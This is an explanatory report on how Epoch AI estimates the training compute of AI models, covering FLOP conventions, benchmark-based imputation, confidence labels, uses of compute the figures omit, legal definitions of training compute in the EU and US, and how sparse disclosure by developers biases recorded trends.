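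Utilization also has two definitions. DataHub, a website that republishes Epoch's files, lists model FLOP utilization and hardware FLOP utilization in separate columns. The first counts only the operations that the model's design requires. The second also counts operations that the chips repeat, for instance when they recalculate intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory. Hardware utilization is therefore usually higher, and using it in the hardware formula gives a higher FLOP estimate than counting the model's operations would.

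The last convention is that Epoch's figure for training compute includes the compute of any pre-trained model the developer used as a component, while fine-tuning compute has its own column. This is reasonable for describing one model, but adding up the figures for two models built on the same pre-trained model counts the pre-trained model's compute twice. The figures also omit some stages of training, which is a larger issue and affects recent models most.

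The table shows how much each choice can matter.

| Convention | Epoch's rule | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | Two FLOP | Counting one halves the figure |
| Number precision | No adjustment | Weighting by length would lower the figures for 8-bit and 16-bit training relative to 32-bit training |
| Utilization, if unknown | Typically 30–50 percent, from comparable models | The top of the range gives 1.7 times the bottom |
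| Mixture-of-experts | Active experts only | Counting all parameters can raise the figure tenfold |
| Pre-trained components | Included | Adding up related models can count the same compute twice |

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

The developers of many recent models publish neither the number of parameters nor the chips used for training, but anyone can test the models. Epoch's researchers can then infer, or "impute," a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because models trained on more compute usually score higher.

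According to Epoch AI, the researchers collect scores on many benchmarks, including those of models such as Llama 3 whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, they fit a sigmoid relating compute to score, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off near the maximum score. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model with unknown compute. Combining many benchmarks improves the estimate. They also use any available information about the developer's computing resources.

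A made-up curve shows the arithmetic. Suppose that scores on a benchmark follow this equation, where C is training compute in FLOP:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (log₁₀ C − 25)))

A model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP would score 50 percent, and one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP would score about 88 percent. Solving the equation for C gives:

log₁₀ C = 25 + ½ × ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 62 percent therefore implies about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 63 percent implies only 5 percent more. But a score of 97 percent implies 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 98 percent implies 60 percent more. Near the top of the scale, one extra point can change the estimate more than varying utilization across its whole usual range. This is a reason to use many benchmarks and to leave out those that the best models have nearly solved.

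Epoch's researchers cross-validate the method by leaving out some of the benchmark results, repeating the fit, and checking whether the estimates stay reasonable. This can show that an estimate depends too heavily on one test, but it can't confirm that the estimate is right, because the benchmarks could all lead to the same wrong answer.

This could happen if the developer has better methods than the developers of the models used to fit the curves. For example, if the developer needs only a third as much compute as they do to reach the same scores, the imputed figure will be three times too high on every benchmark. Epoch's researchers try to limit this error by fitting the curves to models with similar algorithmic efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, they used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But the efficiency of a model with undisclosed compute is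 unknown, so they have to judge which models are similar.

An imputed estimate is best understood as the compute that a model similar to those in the comparison group would have needed to get the same scores. It can still be useful. For example, if a company's model gets the same scores as models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, it probably wasn't trained with only 10²³.

Epoch warns against using imputed estimates to study the relationship between benchmark scores and compute. The estimates already assume that relationship, so including them would be circular. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to 20 models with known compute and uses it to impute the compute of 20 more. The imputed models will lie on that curve, so if the researcher then fits a curve to all 40, the average distance from the curve will halve. The margin of error on the slope will also roughly halve, even though the imputed models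 add no new information about the relationship.

To avoid this, Epoch recommends filtering the database by a column that records how each estimate was made. The republished files on DataHub include this column, though not in every subset of the data. Someone who copies only the names and compute figures into a new spreadsheet loses this information.

### Confidence labels

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch has defined its confidence labels as 90 percent confidence intervals since June 2024. If the labels are accurate, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for about nine in ten entries labeled Confident.

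The labels can also be used to estimate typical errors. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of estimates would be within a factor of 2 of the true value for Confident, 4 for Likely, and 8 for Speculative. Only about 40 percent of Speculative estimates would be within a factor of 3.

Epoch AI chooses the label by looking at which parts of an estimate rest on assumptions:

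- An entry is Confident if the developer reported the details directly or if the researchers could calculate them without assumptions. An unknown utilization doesn't change this on its own, because the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 is narrow compared with a factor of 3.
- Further ambiguity can make an entry Likely. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, wrote that they trained it for a week on one V100. They didn't report the number precision or whether they used the tensor cores, which could change the compute by a factor of 4.
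- An entry is usually Speculative if the researchers had to use plausible ranges for basic facts such as the hardware and the training time.

Epoch AI labels an estimate Speculative when it is based on evidence such as leaked information, benchmark scores or vague statements like "months" of training. It marks these estimates with a small question mark on its graphs.

Each entry has one label for training compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on whichever recorded value is the most uncertain. A model whose developer published its exact training compute could therefore be labeled Speculative because its dataset size is a guess. Excluding all Speculative entries from a study of compute may remove some good compute figures. The database also has columns for the lower and upper bounds of training compute, which, when filled in, are more useful for deciding which compute figures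 to exclude.

Epoch uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as its example of a Speculative entry. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, hardware or training time. Epoch used secondhand reports to estimate roughly what hardware OpenAI used and for how long, then applied the hardware method.

Suppose the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of 3, the training time by a factor of 2, and the utilization by a factor of 1.3, each with 90 percent confidence. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.8. This would be a Likely estimate, well short of the factor of 31 that Speculative allows. The larger range makes sense if the reports themselves might be wrong, since a leaked number of chips can be precise but false.

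Other calculations use Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute as a unit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) combined Epoch's estimates of GPT-4's compute and training time with Epoch's data on data centers. It used 16-bit speeds to match the way OpenAI trained GPT-4, and found that the largest data center could do more than 20 such training runs a month. If GPT-4 needed three times as much compute as Epoch estimates, the data center could do about seven a month.

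### How Epoch estimated Grok 4

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI did not publish this figure. Epoch AI estimated both the FLOP and the chip-hours largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague".

The researchers started from what they knew about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4. They estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 8.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many chip-seconds, each chip would have to average about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

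That is about 56 percent of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, slightly above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch considers typical. At 30 percent, the same chip-hours would give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50 percent they would give 4.4 × 10²⁶. xAI may have achieved unusually high utilization, or it may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is about twice as high. Both published figures are also approximate, but the estimate still depends on either favorable conditions or compute that the chip-hours don't include.

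The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio gives a total only if the amount for Grok 3 is known. If pre-training stayed the same size and reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took 2 percent as much compute as pre-training, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 would take 20 percent as much, and total training compute would be 1.2 times the pre-training compute. If the Grok 3 figure was 10 percent, the total for Grok 4 would be twice the pre-training compute.

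Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to convert chip-hours into FLOP. The model has to write many answers before the developers can reward the good ones, and chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went to pre-training at 50 percent utilization and half to reinforcement learning at 15 percent, the average utilization would be 32.5 percent and the total would be about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the same chip-hours could produce a total much lower than the published figure.

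Epoch estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways, from the price of renting H100s and from the cost of owning and powering them, and both gave about $490 million. This agreement isn't evidence that the estimate of 246 million chip-hours is right, because both calculations use it.

The uncertainty also affects Grok 4's rank. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reprints Epoch's figures, lists the three largest training runs as Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁶ and Grok 3 at 3 × 10²⁶. The largest is only about 1.6 times the smallest, and even an estimate labeled Confident may be off by more than that, so GPT-4.5 may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

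## Which uses of compute do the training figures leave out?

Even when exact, a model's recorded training compute leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that came before it, the compute other models used to help train it, and the compute used to run it after release. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 add up to about $6.8 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for about $0.5 billion of that, or 7 percent.

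### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI has described its training compute figure in two ways that don't quite match. In a joint 2025 post, writers from Epoch and Google DeepMind said that Epoch takes "an unweighted sum of its pre-training and post-training compute" for each model and excludes ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. But Epoch's database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute. According to the documentation, Epoch treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that or clearly started from a pre-trained model in a distinct phase of training.

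That second test would cover most post-training, because reinforcement learning for a language model normally starts from a pre-trained model. Taken literally, the documentation puts reinforcement learning in the fine-tuning column, while the post puts it in the main figure. Both could be right if the main figure includes all training and the fine-tuning column only shows how much of it was fine-tuning. That reading fits the documentation's description of the main figure as "total training compute."

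The training compute figure includes pre-training and excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The column heading doesn't show whether a particular model's figure also includes reinforcement learning. It probably does for the largest recent models, since Epoch had to account for reinforcement learning when it estimated Grok 4's training compute. For other models, the best guide is the notes on how the researchers made the estimate.

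Leaving out reinforcement learning makes little difference for some models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training the base model. Omitting the reinforcement learning would lower the total by about 17 percent, which is minor next to the factor of 3 that a Confident label allows. If a developer spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the omission would halve the total.

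Compute for reinforcement learning has been growing quickly. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. By 2025, they estimated, compute for reasoning training (post-training that teaches a model to work through problems step by step) was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer whose reasoning training used 10 percent as much compute as its pre-training would need only one tenfold increase to match it. That pace can't have lasted long, because a full year of it would multiply compute 250 to 10,000 times. But even much slower growth could make reinforcement learning the larger part of training compute.

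An unweighted sum also treats every operation as equally useful. The post compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it, with extra compute equal to less than 10 percent of what GPT-4o's pre-training used. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. The post argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the score. The extra training doesn't explain all of the gain, because o1 was also allowed to reason for longer when it answered.

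### Work done by other models

Synthetic data takes compute because a model has to write it. The largest share in the post is for phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft. Generating its synthetic data with the stronger GPT-4o took about 25 percent of its pre-training compute budget. Including that compute would raise the recorded figure by about 25 percent if the budget excludes data generation, or by about a third if the budget includes it. The post describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case, so for most models of that time the omitted compute was probably smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

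Developers also use models in ways that are harder to classify. Moonshot AI had models generate whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and rubrics for grading the results. Other developers use models to filter training data or to add reasoning steps to simple math problems.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher." DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute would make algorithmic efficiency look better than it was. Adding the compute used to train BERT would make DistilBERT's figure about 34 times as high.

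Epoch's figure for a distilled model probably leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, because the figure covers pre-trained components and a teacher's parameters don't end up in the student. But including the teacher's compute could count it more than once. Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. If both students' figures included Behemoth's full training compute, a total for all three models would count it three times.

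Reward models are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning to determine which ones to reward. Training one may require millions of answers from another model. OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The post describes the compute behind reward models as substantial but gives no amount.

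### Experiments and unreleased models

Experiments are the largest omission measured so far within R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what share of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The third was OpenAI, which Epoch had studied earlier.

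For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu mostly took each model's training compute from Epoch's database and converted it into dollars using assumptions about utilization and chip rental prices. They then divided the cost of the final training runs by R&D compute spending. Companies pay for training before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

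The last column of the table is a separate calculation of what the share would be in FLOP if the rest of R&D ran at half the utilization of the final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Share in FLOP, if other R&D ran at half the utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |
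| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |

Shares of spending and shares of FLOP can differ because chips cost money even while they are idle. Experiments involve waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, so Denain and Wu expect them to do less computing per dollar than a final run. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. But for final runs to account for half of OpenAI's R&D FLOP, the rest of its R&D would have to run at about a ninth of the final runs' utilization. For MiniMax, the rest would have to run at a bit less than a third.

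The individual percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, but this is too low because the R&D spending still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's reported spending covers only fees to outside compute providers, so its true share is below 12.3 percent if the company also did a lot of research on its own hardware.

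Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The geometric mean of the second range is about a third of that of the first, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much using the appendix's range.

OpenAI's share is based on spending figures from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so that the research compute bought in 2024 cost $2 billion. This assumption makes little difference to the share for final runs, which would be 8 percent of $6 billion in total R&D compute if OpenAI spread the cost over three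 years, and 12 percent of $4 billion if it didn't spread the cost at all.

Epoch estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give a cost of about $390 million, which is most of OpenAI's total for final runs.

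Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy methods that already work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from three companies.

### Mistaking the database for a company's total

A company's recorded training runs don't account for all of its compute. One study of how readily AI companies substitute compute for researchers came close to assuming they do, because it estimated each company's training compute from Epoch's data on notable models. For 2023 and 2024, its method gave OpenAI about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research.

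A critic objected that 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about $30 million, while OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The $30 million is roughly right, since an H100 at 30 percent utilization would need about 12 million hours to do that much work, which costs $24 million at $2 an hour. The training figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is also much too low. At the critic's price per operation, it would cost about $90 million, but OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024.

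One of the study's authors replied that the error might not affect the main result. The study compared two ratios, compute per researcher and researchers' wages relative to the price of compute, and measured substitution by the slope of the line relating their logarithms. If every company's true compute is 30 times the recorded amount, the line moves up but its slope stays the same.

This reply holds only if the missing share is unrelated to wages and compute prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute and recorded compute per researcher rises by a factor of 1.5, which gives a slope of 0.58. If experiments also grew faster than final runs, so that true compute per researcher rose by a factor of 1.95, the slope would be 0.96. The recorded figures would then make compute look like a much poorer substitute for researchers than the true figures would.

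If the database always recorded a tenth of the compute behind a model, the measured growth rate would still be right. If the recorded share fell from 95 percent to 50 percent over five years, a measured growth rate of fivefold a year would mean true growth of about 5.7-fold a year. Omissions therefore distort trends in training compute fairly little, but those trends don't show a company's total compute.

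### Inference

A developer pays for most of a model's training once, but pays for inference as long as people use the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites older figures: inference took 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Meta reported a 65 percent share in 2022.

Epoch AI's estimates put inference at about 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, or $1.8 billion, compared with $5 billion for R&D. By 2025 the two took roughly equal shares. Epoch put OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $17 billion in 2025, or about $8 billion each for inference and R&D. The 2024 inference figure leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Estimates of chip fleets include compute for inference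 but usually don't separate it from other uses.

Inference compute can also make a model more capable without changing its training compute. One method is to have the model answer a question many times and pick the best answer. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 5 percent of attempts, and there is a reliable way to recognize a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Longer reasoning and tools such as web search and programming environments can also improve performance. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes Claude much better at programming by giving it access to tools and databases.

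Epoch infers some training figures from benchmark scores. If a model gets its scores partly through long reasoning, and the models it is compared with don't, Epoch's estimate of its training compute will be too high.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that regulators also overlook inference. None of the compute thresholds he examined in the EU, the United States and Britain attaches any obligation to it. In his hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. The extra inference costs money each time someone uses the model.

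### What the law counts

The legal definitions of training compute differ from Epoch's and from one another. The EU's is the broadest. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when they check whether the model poses systemic risk. This includes synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out:

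- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the training of teacher models used in distillation
- the training of reward models
- operations that chips repeat to save memory

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers can use either of Epoch's two main methods, and their estimates must be accurate to within 30 percent. This is much stricter than Epoch's factor of 3, but developers know their own utilization. When the Commission estimated the compute of two models from their public descriptions, it faced the same gaps as Epoch and assumed 50 percent utilization for both, the top of Epoch's usual range. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began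 on August 2, 2026.

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, the threshold applied to the sum of pre-training and post-training compute and excluded compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch calculates its figure the same way.

California uses the same threshold. Its 2025 law covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute, but it included any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature removed both provisions and adopted California's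 definition almost word for word, so New York's law no longer covers a small model just because it was distilled from a very large one.

The table compares the definitions. "Not listed" means that the activity doesn't appear in the definition, so a court or regulator might still decide that it counts.

| Use of compute | Epoch's database | EU guidelines | Revoked US order | California and New York |
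|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted, according to the 2025 post; the documentation lists fine-tuning separately | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Left out | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out | Not listed |
| Training of teacher models | Probably left out | Left out | Left out | Not listed |
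| Training of reward models | Probably left out | Left out | Left out | Not listed |
| Exploratory experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not listed |
| Inference for users | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not listed |

These differences can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. Epoch's sum would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while the Commission's total would include the synthetic data and come to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Neither total would include the compute used to train a teacher model, even if that were 10²⁶ FLOP.

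An outside estimate can't settle such a close case, but Epoch's count of models above the threshold is a reasonable guide to how many the EU rules might cover.

### Training compute as a first filter

Despite these gaps, the researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind defend using training compute to choose which models to scrutinize. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The researchers also expect the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most capable models. Regulators could then evaluate the selected models to find out what they can do.

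Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds a useful first screen that needs to be combined with rules for models in use. He also cites a stronger objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

Regulators can use training compute as a first filter without exact figures, since a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will almost always deserve more attention than one trained with 10²². The filter works less well among the leading models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, each full generation of OpenAI's models had historically used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute alone would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

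The EU's training-compute threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would also let more distilled models and models that rely on heavy inference fall below it. The capabilities of these models are the hardest to judge from recorded training compute.

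## What happens to the trends when developers disclose little?

A trend in training compute can include a model only if someone has recorded the model and estimated its compute. Many recent models don't meet both conditions, because the developers of the leading models withhold technical details, some models never become public, and many small ones go unrecorded. These gaps bias the trends in different directions, so it helps to start with the rules for which models count.

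### How a model enters the database

According to Epoch AI, a model can enter the database if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to machine learning, it learns from data, and someone has trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical study of similar systems does not qualify because nobody trained a model for it.

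Epoch's staff then mark the model as notable if it passes at least one of six tests.

| Test | Models it favors | Models it tends to miss or add late |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 citations | Older models described in papers | Recent models and products without a paper |
| Training cost over $1 million, or over 1 percent of the costliest model's cost if that is higher | Recent large models | Models whose cost nobody can estimate |
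| Over a million monthly users | Consumer products | Research models |
| Best result at the time, usually on a recognized benchmark | Fields with established tests | Fields without them |
| Historical significance | Models that later writers singled out | New models whose influence isn't clear yet |
| Staff judgment | Models that Epoch's staff know well | Models from places and fields they follow less |

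The thresholds for two of these tests have risen. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000, and Epoch AI's data download page still gives that number. Its changelog doesn't record the switch to 5,000. The cost threshold rises as frontier models become more expensive to train. If Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, a new model must cost about $4.9 million to pass, so a $3 million model that would once have qualified no longer does on cost alone.

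The database's staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. In a family of related models, they prefer the version that used the most compute. This keeps one design from dominating the statistics, but it also makes the typical model in the database larger than the typical model developers train.

The top-ten rule for frontier models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) can only rank models that have compute estimates. Suppose the tenth-largest recorded model used 10²⁶ FLOP, and five unrecorded models used 2 × 10²⁶ each. A new model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would enter the recorded top ten, although it could actually rank fifteenth. When the largest models have no estimates, smaller ones continue to qualify as frontier models.

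### Public models without technical details

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while the frontier labs had stopped reporting theirs. The flat trend mostly reflects the developers that still publish their counts, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that it probably understates real growth. Stanford HAI treats training compute as a safer measure because outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help.

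According to Stanford HAI, several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have no published parameter count, dataset size or training duration. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate training compute by counting operations, and they lack the training time needed for the hardware method. They have to rely on leaks, executives' remarks and benchmark scores.

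*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) counts how many of 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026 have compute estimates, using mainly Epoch's data. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute figure. Only 8 of the 27 closed systems did, and none of the closed systems released in 2026 did. The paper is a single-author preprint covering a selection of systems, so the exact percentages may not hold for all models, but the gap between open and closed systems is too large to be an accident of selection.

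An Epoch AI list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but eight of them have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch's researchers wouldn't infer compute from the benchmark scores of reasoning models, or from those of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the models they could compare it with and had probably benefited from better training methods. This fallback for models without published technical details therefore works worst for the newest ones.

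Some figures on the list depend on other estimates. Epoch estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute from benchmark scores, assumed that Anthropic had scaled that model up to make Sonnet 4, and reasoned that Opus 4, a larger model, needed still more. This gave about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4, which Epoch reasonably labels Speculative.

Such figures can also change a lot. The list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores, and Grok 3 as 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch's more recent figures are about 4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. The estimate for GPT-4.5 went from about a seventh of Grok 3's to about a third more. When Epoch tested the score-based method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The revision to GPT-4.5, a factor of about 6, is outside that interval.

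Outsiders can often establish that a closed model probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still useful to know. Estimating a growth rate requires more precision, and it also requires the recorded models to resemble the missing ones. The missing models differ because the companies that train the largest models often withhold the details.

Missing estimates can make growth look slower than it is. Suppose ten large models come out each year, five closed and five open. In the first year, the closed models use 10²⁶ FLOP each and the open ones use 3 × 10²⁵. In the second year, both groups use five times as much. If every model has an estimate in both years, the geometric mean rises fivefold. If the closed models have no estimates in the second year, the recorded geometric mean rises only 2.7-fold, from 5.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

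The gap also limits forecasts that use compute to predict capabilities. Costa found 26 systems, all closed, for which METR had measured the length of task they can complete. Only seven of these also had a compute estimate, so only those seven can be used to relate compute to task length.

### The frontier since Grok 4

Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly because xAI disclosed information about it. A larger run would not be listed if its developer disclosed nothing about it.

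If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026:

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^(17/12) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁷

Grok 4 is a reasonable starting point because it was close to the trend. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 3, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, gives 5.9 × 10²⁶ for July. Starting from Grok 4, fourfold growth a year would give 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and sixfold growth 6.3 × 10²⁷.

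No public estimate shows whether any developer has trained a model of that size. Informal guesses online put some 2026 models above 10²⁷ FLOP. On November 18, 2026, the ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Publications* included a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks, but no estimate of the compute used to train a 2026 model. Epoch may have a figure for some closed 2026 model outside Costa's sample, but evidently not one above Grok 4's.

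The record is therefore consistent with very different growth rates. If the largest run by December 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP, growth since Grok 4 has slowed to 1.6-fold a year. If it used 2 × 10²⁷, growth has been 2.7-fold a year. If nobody has exceeded Grok 4, there has been no growth.

There are good reasons to think that growth did slow for a while. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's even though, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes a researcher named You, who says that companies are spending a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they pay for a very large run. Grok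 4 may also have made others more cautious. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't judged markedly better than smaller rivals.

But the same Epoch analysis predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI now has models with that name, but outsiders can't check the prediction. A slowdown in final training runs and a slowdown in disclosure would look the same in the database.

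A running-maximum chart makes this hard to see. Each point is the largest estimate so far, so the line stays flat until a new record is set. Poleg's chart of frontier training compute is of this kind, with one vertical unit for each factor of ten. If Grok 4 is still the largest entry, the line has been flat at 26.7 since July 2025, while the fivefold trend would reach 27.7 in December 2026. A one-unit difference is easy to miss on a chart that starts in 2010.

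The chart also lists August 2026 as its latest observation, so it looks current even if the last record is more than a year old. A clearer version would end the solid line at the last record and mark the release dates of the large models that have no estimate.

### Models that never become public

Epoch includes only publicly known models. Its researchers expect the largest models at any given time to be known. This has probably been true for most of the past decade, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it.

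A company can also use a model without selling it. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it, and used it as a teacher for smaller models. Epoch's mid-2025 list includes Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked as preliminary. If Meta hadn't announced the model, its compute would have appeared nowhere, because Epoch's figures for distilled models probably leave out the teacher's compute.

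Nobody outside the companies knows how many unreleased models exist, but the companies could easily afford them. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding the final training runs of its released models. An unreleased model that cost as much as GPT-4.5, about $390 million, would have used less than a tenth of that. The spending figures therefore can't rule out that OpenAI trained such a model, but they don't show that it did.

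The database dates a model by its publication, so delays between training and release can also distort the trends. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate. But if the delay grows by six months, the public frontier falls a further six months behind the real one, which is a factor of 2.2 at fivefold growth a year.

### Small models

The database misses many more models far below the frontier, though each one matters less. In its 2025 study of compute thresholds, Epoch AI warned that the total number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections. It knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate.

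The notability tests removed about half of the models that Epoch had found, and missing estimates removed about half of the rest. Epoch had therefore found about four times as many models as remained. Including models that nobody had recorded would raise the total further, by an unknown amount.

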